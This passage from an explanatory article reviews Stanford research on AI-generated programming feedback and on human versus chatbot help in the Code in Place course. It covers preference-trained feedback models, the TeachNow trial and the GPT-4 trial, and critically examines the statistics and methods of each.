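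The evidence that the feedback improved students' style is weaker. Instructors graded a sample of programs without knowing who had viewed the feedback, and viewers improved more than non-viewers. However, students chose whether to view it, and more motivated students may be more likely both to view it and to improve. Among viewers who then edited their style, 79% made changes the tool had suggested. The LLM also made mistakes, and once praised the comments in a program that had none.

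### Training on teachers' preferences

General-purpose LLMs aren't adapted to how a particular course explains things. In *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback* (2025), Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech trained a smaller model, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, to match the preferences of a course's staff. The study covered feedback on written answers in a university probability course, so its results may not apply to programs.

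For each answer, a teaching assistant saw two suggested comments, normally one from the Llama model and one from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The assistant could pick one, edit one or write a new comment. Each decision gave the team at least one pair of comments, one preferred and one rejected, and they retrained the model on these pairs after each assignment. The training method, Direct Preference Optimization, makes the preferred comment more likely and the rejected one less likely. For each pair, it reduces this loss:

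$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

Here y_w is the preferred comment and y_l is the rejected one. The new model assigns a comment the probability π, and the original model assigned it π₀. The constant β limits how far the new model drifts from the original, and σ again maps a number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start of training, both fractions are 1, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of the preferred comment and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.41.

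In a blind test, ten current or former members of the course staff preferred the trained model's feedback 56.8% of the time and GPT-4o's 40.2% of the time. In the other 3% of comparisons, they found neither suitable for students. They liked the trained model's feedback for being more specific, though some found it wordy.

The team also used the system in two runs of the course, with 330 and 289 students. The table shows whose comments the teaching assistants used. It leaves out the fourth round, in which a bug hid students' equations from the models.

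| Round | Assistant's own | Llama model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before preference training) | 71.2% | 12.5% | 16.3% |
| 2 | 49.2% | 29.7% | 21.1% |
| 3 | 68.9% | 16.3% | 14.8% |
| 5 | 58.7% | 27.5% | 13.8% |

Assistants chose the preference-trained Llama model's comments more often than GPT-4o's in each of these rounds, but they used their own more often than either. The questions and graders changed between rounds, so the table is not good evidence of steady improvement.

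Woodrow and colleagues also had GPT-4o score the comments. It gave the trained model a higher overall score (0.72) than the teachers (0.68), which fits poorly with what the assistants did in practice. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the teachers' comments scored 0.32 for suggesting improvements, compared with 0.16 for the trained model's. The study did not measure how students used the feedback or whether they learned more from it.

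### Smaller models

Large commercial language models cost money to run, and a university that uses one has to send student work to an outside company. In *Aligning Small Language Models for Programming Feedback*, Koutcheme, Woodrow and Piech (2026) tested whether a model with only 3 billion parameters, small enough for a university to run itself, could give feedback on student programs. They gave it prompts built around a rubric and trained it on examples of feedback and by reinforcement learning, which rewards better outputs.

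Koutcheme and colleagues used the model in a very large online programming course. Fifty-three teaching assistants rated its feedback alongside feedback from untrained and partly trained versions of the model, from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. An LLM also judged the results. On key measures, training cut the small model's gap with a large model from more than 80 percentage points to 10. The trained model reported nonexistent errors less often, and the assistants often rated its feedback as helpful. But it missed some problems in students' code, and the researchers concluded that larger models may still be needed for a full diagnosis. GPT-4.1 was already an older model when the paper appeared, so the gap with the best models was probably wider than 10 points.

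## Code in Place and its trials of human and AI help

Piech's team tried ProtoTransformer and the style-feedback tool in Code in Place, which he and Sahami started in spring 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The course teaches the first half of CS106A and keeps its small groups and section leaders. In an article from Stanford Digital Education, a university office, Piech calls the section leaders "the special sauce" that sets the course apart from massive open online courses.

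Piech's interest in teaching on this scale goes back to his childhood. In Stanford HAI's *How An AI-based “Super Teaching Assistant” Could Revolutionize Learning* (2020), he suggests that few people in his neighbourhood in Kenya could have met a professor who knew computer graphics.

### How the course works

The first run had about 900 section leaders. Piech later wrote about it for Scientific American, under a headline that put the class at more than 10,000 students from 120 countries. In *5 Takeaways from being a Section Leader for Stanford's CS106A*, Plumer, one of the volunteers, describes a five-week course with weekly 40-minute sections of 8 to 12 students. The course now lasts six weeks, and, according to Stanford Engineering, sections usually have about 10 students. Stanford staff lecture on video, and students write Python programs in their web browsers each week.

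Students have to apply, and in 2023 the application included a qualification test with separate scores for coding and effort. Code in Place also vets volunteers, who in 2023 spent about an hour a week teaching a section and another hour answering questions on a forum. The number of student places depends on how many volunteers sign up, according to Summify's *Stanford's Code in Place Info Session with Mehran Sahami*, a machine-made summary of a talk.

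Piech and his colleagues have also used the course to study how to train volunteers. For a 2023 project called GPTeach, they built practice sessions in which an LLM played the students. In another project, section leaders received automated feedback on how well they picked up on their students' ideas.

Foothill College, a community college in California, adapted Code in Place as a for-credit course. The course began in spring 2024 and was still running in autumn 2025, according to Stanford Digital Education. Eric Reed, who chairs Foothill's computer science department, said the section leaders were a key reason for adopting it, because they let the college give many more online students individual attention.

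### Enrolment and completion

Burks (2026) reports in *Creators of Code in Place champion human connection in two new courses* that nearly 100,000 students and 10,000 instructors had gone through the course by September 2026. The student total is hard to reconcile with the numbers for individual years. The first three runs, in 2020, 2021 and 2023, had about 10,000, 12,000 and 9,000 students, or 31,000 altogether. Stanford earlier gave totals of 30,000 and then 40,000. Woodrow describes a normal year as having more than 10,000 students and 1,000 volunteers. Three more years of that size would bring the total to a little over 60,000, which is also the number in the summary of Sahami's talk. The total could reach 100,000 only if recent classes were far larger or the count included people who used the materials without joining a section.

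Reported completion rates also vary. Plumer saw a figure of 50% on the course forum in 2020, the summary of Sahami's talk gives 50–60%, Stanford Digital Education reports 65%, and Piech told Burks it was about 70%. All are well above the usual rate for MOOCs, which the same sources put at 5% to 15%. But the comparison favors Code in Place, because its students have already completed an application and a test, while anyone can sign up for a typical MOOC on impulse.

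Burks does not say how Piech counts completion, and the choice of starting point could change the rate a lot. In 2023 the course admitted 8,762 students, of whom 5,831 were still active after the first week. If 4,000 had finished, the completion rate would be 46% counting from admission but 69% counting from the end of the first week.

### TeachNow

A randomised trial is the best way to find out what human help adds. Researchers offer help to students chosen at random, so with enough students, those who get the offer and those who don't start out alike on average, even in things that are hard to measure, such as motivation. If the groups later differ by more than chance can explain, the offer caused the difference. This works only if the researchers compare everyone who was offered help with everyone who wasn't. As with the style feedback, a comparison that includes only the students who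 took up the offer is no longer fully random.

*TeachNow*, by Malik, Woodrow and colleagues, describes a system that lets volunteer teachers start help sessions whenever they have time. The team built it because volunteers often had twenty minutes free at unpredictable times, while students in ordinary office hours had to wait for help, sometimes for days. When a volunteer presses a button, the software finds students who are working on an assignment at that moment and have had no offer in the past 24 hours. It offers a session to one at random, who has 30 seconds to accept before the software tries someone else. The volunteer and the student then meet by video and see the student's code. Both can run it, but only the student can edit it.

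In the 2023 run, 102 of the 600 volunteers tried TeachNow. They held 411 sessions with 375 students, averaging half an hour each. Students accepted about 24% of the volunteers' offers. When volunteers couldn't find a student, most went offline instead of doing other work for the course, which suggests that TeachNow drew on time the course would otherwise have lost. Some volunteers were frustrated by students who only wanted to chat.

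For two weeks, only a random 35% of students could receive offers. Each time one of them accepted, the team looked among the other 65% for comparison students who were online at the same moment, working on the same assignment and within one percentage point of the helped student's progress through the course. In the abstract, Malik and colleagues report that a session raised retention, the share of students still active, by almost 15%. But in the results they write that almost 30% more of the comparison group had dropped out a week later, and they don't reconcile the two figures.

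The larger problem is that chance decided only which students were eligible for an offer of help. Every helped student had accepted an offer, while the comparison students never had one to accept or refuse. About three-quarters of offers failed, so the comparison group probably included many students who would have refused. If students who accept a video call with a stranger are also more committed to the course, they would drop out less often even if the session had no effect.

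Malik and colleagues acknowledged this but thought the effect was probably small, because the two groups had made similar progress in the days before the session. That is weak evidence, since the team had chosen the comparison students for their similar progress. Comparing all eligible students with all ineligible ones would have avoided the problem, but so few students had a session that any benefit, averaged over the whole group, might have been too small to detect.

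### The GPT-4 trial

The same class took part in a trial of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. In *The GPT Surprise*, Nie, Chandak and colleagues (2024) randomly chose 60% of the 5,831 students still active after the first week. At the start of week 4, these students received an email and a new button on the course home page, linking to a version of GPT-4 set up to avoid giving away homework answers. Nine days later, everyone could take an optional exam. Only 14.2% of the students with access used the chatbot before the exam.

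| | Offered GPT-4 | Not offered GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 3,581 | 2,250 |
| Took the exam | 44.1% | 48.4% |
| Average score of those who took it | 87.0 | 86.1 |
| Average score, counting absentees as zero | 38.4 | 41.7 |

The offer reduced exam participation by 4.3 percentage points. This is the trial's strongest result because it compares everyone in the two randomly chosen groups. Homework completion in week 6 fell by a similar amount. These declines surprised Nie and colleagues, since new features usually make students more active for a while, and had done so in earlier Code in Place experiments.

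Most of the students with access never opened the chatbot, so the announcement itself may have put some of them off. Nie and colleagues suggested that it made students worry about programming jobs. Almost half the class hoped to get a programming job, and the drop was concentrated among people aged 23 to 40 and those with a little coding experience. But within the group offered GPT-4, students who wanted a programming job took the exam almost as often (43.4%) as the others (44.7%). The researchers also considered distrust of AI and discouragement at seeing a machine easily do what beginners find hard. Some students may instead have left to learn from ChatGPT directly, and the course would have counted them as dropouts even if they learned successfully.

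#### Did GPT-4 raise exam scores?

Students who used GPT-4 scored 88.4 on average, but they had also been more active before the trial began. To allow for this, Nie and colleagues estimated the gain among users from the difference between the two random groups. The control group should contain about the same share of students who would have used GPT-4 if they had been offered it. If the offer did nothing for the scores of non-users, the whole difference must come from users:

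$$\text{gain per user} = \frac{\text{difference between the groups' average scores}}{\text{share of the offered group who used GPT-4}}$$

Among students who took the exam, those offered GPT-4 scored an average of 0.9 points higher, and about 20% of them had used it. Dividing 0.9 by 0.20 gives a gain of about 4.5 points per user. The team's preferred estimate was 6.8 points, which used a machine-learning model to fill in scores for students who skipped the exam. Its 90% confidence interval ran from 0.3 to 14.1 points, and the result was not statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of tests.

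More than half the students skipped the exam, so the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about them. The model assumes that absent students would have scored like exam-takers with similar records. The formula assumes that the offer affected scores only through use of GPT-4, but the offer also changed who took the exam. If it deterred weaker students in particular from taking the exam, the average among those who took it would rise even if no one had learned more. A difference of 0.9 points is small enough for this to matter. Counting absentees as zero reverses the result, but Nie and colleagues rightly rejected that method because most absentees would have scored above zero.

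#### Students from the poorest countries

The paper's abstract also reports that access raised exam participation among students from countries with a low Human Development Index, the United Nations' measure of health, education and living standards. In this group, 47 of the 111 students with access took the exam (42.3%), compared with 19 of the 69 without it (27.5%).

The p-value for that difference was 0.045, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 4.5% of the time if the offer had no effect. But the team ran 15 tests, and with 15 independent tests, the chance that at least one will fall below the usual 5% threshold by luck is better than even. Nie and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each p-value by 15, which raised this one to about 0.68. The drop in exam participation across the whole class remained significant after the same correction, with a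 p-value of 0.02. The result for poorer countries therefore justifies a larger trial but is not evidence that chatbots help students there.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 is several generations old, and in 2023 only about 2% of students who answered a survey said they had used ChatGPT outside the course. A control group without access to a chatbot would be much harder to find today. Code in Place advertises its human teachers, so it may attract people who don't want to learn from a machine. Students can also leave without penalty, which makes a drop in participation more likely than in a university course.

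### Later chatbot trials

In February 2024, Wang (2024), in *Chatbot Extravaganza!*, set out plans for a further trial in Code in Place. Sierra Wang, a doctoral student advised by Piech and John Mitchell, planned to compare four groups:

- a basic chatbot, much like ChatGPT but with instructions not to reveal answers
- a "grounded" chatbot that looked up course materials and information about the student before replying
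- a "community" chatbot in a shared forum, where students could answer each other and call on the AI when they wanted it
- no chatbot

Wang planned to measure attendance, completed work, and signs of curiosity, such as independent projects and the questions students asked. The plan reflected worries that instant help could weaken students' motivation or make them dependent. Unlike the GPT-4 trial, which compared one chatbot with none, this design could also show whether the type of chatbot matters.

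In 2025, Wang, Thomas Jefferson, Piech and Mitchell published *The Effects of Chatbot Placement, Personification, and Functionality*, a study of chatbots in a worldwide CS1 course. They examined the effects of where the chatbot appears, how much it resembles a person and what it can do. All three relate to a limitation of the GPT-4 trial, in which students had to leave their code and open a separate page that looked like ChatGPT. Nie and colleagues had acknowledged that this design might have affected their results.

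### Piech's views on AI and teachers

Piech had argued against replacing teachers with software before chatbots were good enough to try it. He wrote the essay *A Vision of AI for Joyful Education* for Scientific American with Lisa Einstein, a science educator who was studying international cyber policy. Piech dates it to 2019, although the text refers to the "autonomous tutors of 2020". Researchers had long hoped to build a program that could teach a student on its own, and Piech and Einstein asked whether that was a good goal.

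They described three dangers. First, students could lose contact with teachers and classmates, and with it social skills and motivation. Poorer students might be left with cheap software while richer families paid for human attention. Second, governments or extremists could misuse powerful teaching tools. Third, children's data and online safety could be at risk.

Piech and Einstein did not want researchers to abandon AI in education. They proposed six goals for it:

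- more and better contact between people
- inspiring problems for students to work on
- feedback that needs little student data
- insight into how students work, not just what they hand in
- translation of teaching materials
- protection of children online

Piech was already working on some of these goals. Rubric sampling needed no past student work, and Pensieve recorded the steps students took to write a program. TeachNow later fit the goal of more human contact, since its software matches students with people who teach them.

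In the essay, Piech and Einstein thought that an ideal automated tutor might be as hard to build as general AI, and complained that existing tutors mostly set problems that were easy for a computer to mark. This technical forecast has held up less well than their argument about teachers, since LLMs can now discuss open-ended work with a student. But their main worry was what students might lose even if automated tutors worked well.

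Piech still held this position in September 2026, when he told Burks that AI might add to teaching but "will not replace teachers". He also thinks there are far more potential teachers than schools and universities use. He estimated that up to nearly a billion people would teach for ten hours a year.

As evidence, he cited two randomised trials in Code in Place, which Burks dates to two years earlier. Piech said that ten minutes with a human raised course completion by 10 percentage points, while access to a chatbot lowered it by 3 points. Burks names no publication for these figures, and they match neither of the published 2023 trials. TeachNow sessions averaged half an hour, and the paper reported retention a week later rather than completion. The GPT-4 trial found a 4.3-point fall in exam participation, not course completion. The figures may come from 2024 trials, and Wang's planned group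 without a chatbot would have allowed a comparison like the one Piech described.

The two figures may measure different things, even if both are right. Piech described the effect of talking with a human but only of having access to a chatbot, and most students in the 2023 trial ignored the chatbot. A fair test would offer some students a human and others a chatbot, then compare everyone in each group, whether or not they used the help.

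### Code in Place X and Probability for AI

Piech and his colleagues announced two new online courses for autumn 2026, both with volunteer section leaders. Code in Place X covers similar material to the original at a faster pace. Its instructors include Wang and Juliette Woodrow, both fifth-year doctoral students in Piech's lab.

Students in Code in Place X can use AI however they like in their assignments, but each week they must attend their section and answer the section leader's questions about their work. Wang told Burks that the team is betting that the ability to talk about technical things will remain useful even when AI writes much of the code. Because section leaders check directly whether students understand what they hand in, the team also doesn't need to detect AI use, which is difficult.

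Code in Place depends heavily on its volunteer section leaders, who must be able to write a simple Python program and explain their thinking aloud, and who give two to three hours a week. In an hour-long section of ten students, each student would get at most about six minutes of questions. Section leaders may also set different standards.

Piech and Sahami teach the other course, Probability for AI, themselves. It covers the probability behind modern AI models and assumes only that students know the equation of a straight line, *y = mx + b*. Students build programs with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code. Piech calls the course the first new one in the Code in Place style in five years, and wondered in September whether it would break the record for the most teachers in one class. Burks's article appeared two days before applications closed on 30 September, too early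 to include enrolment numbers or results.
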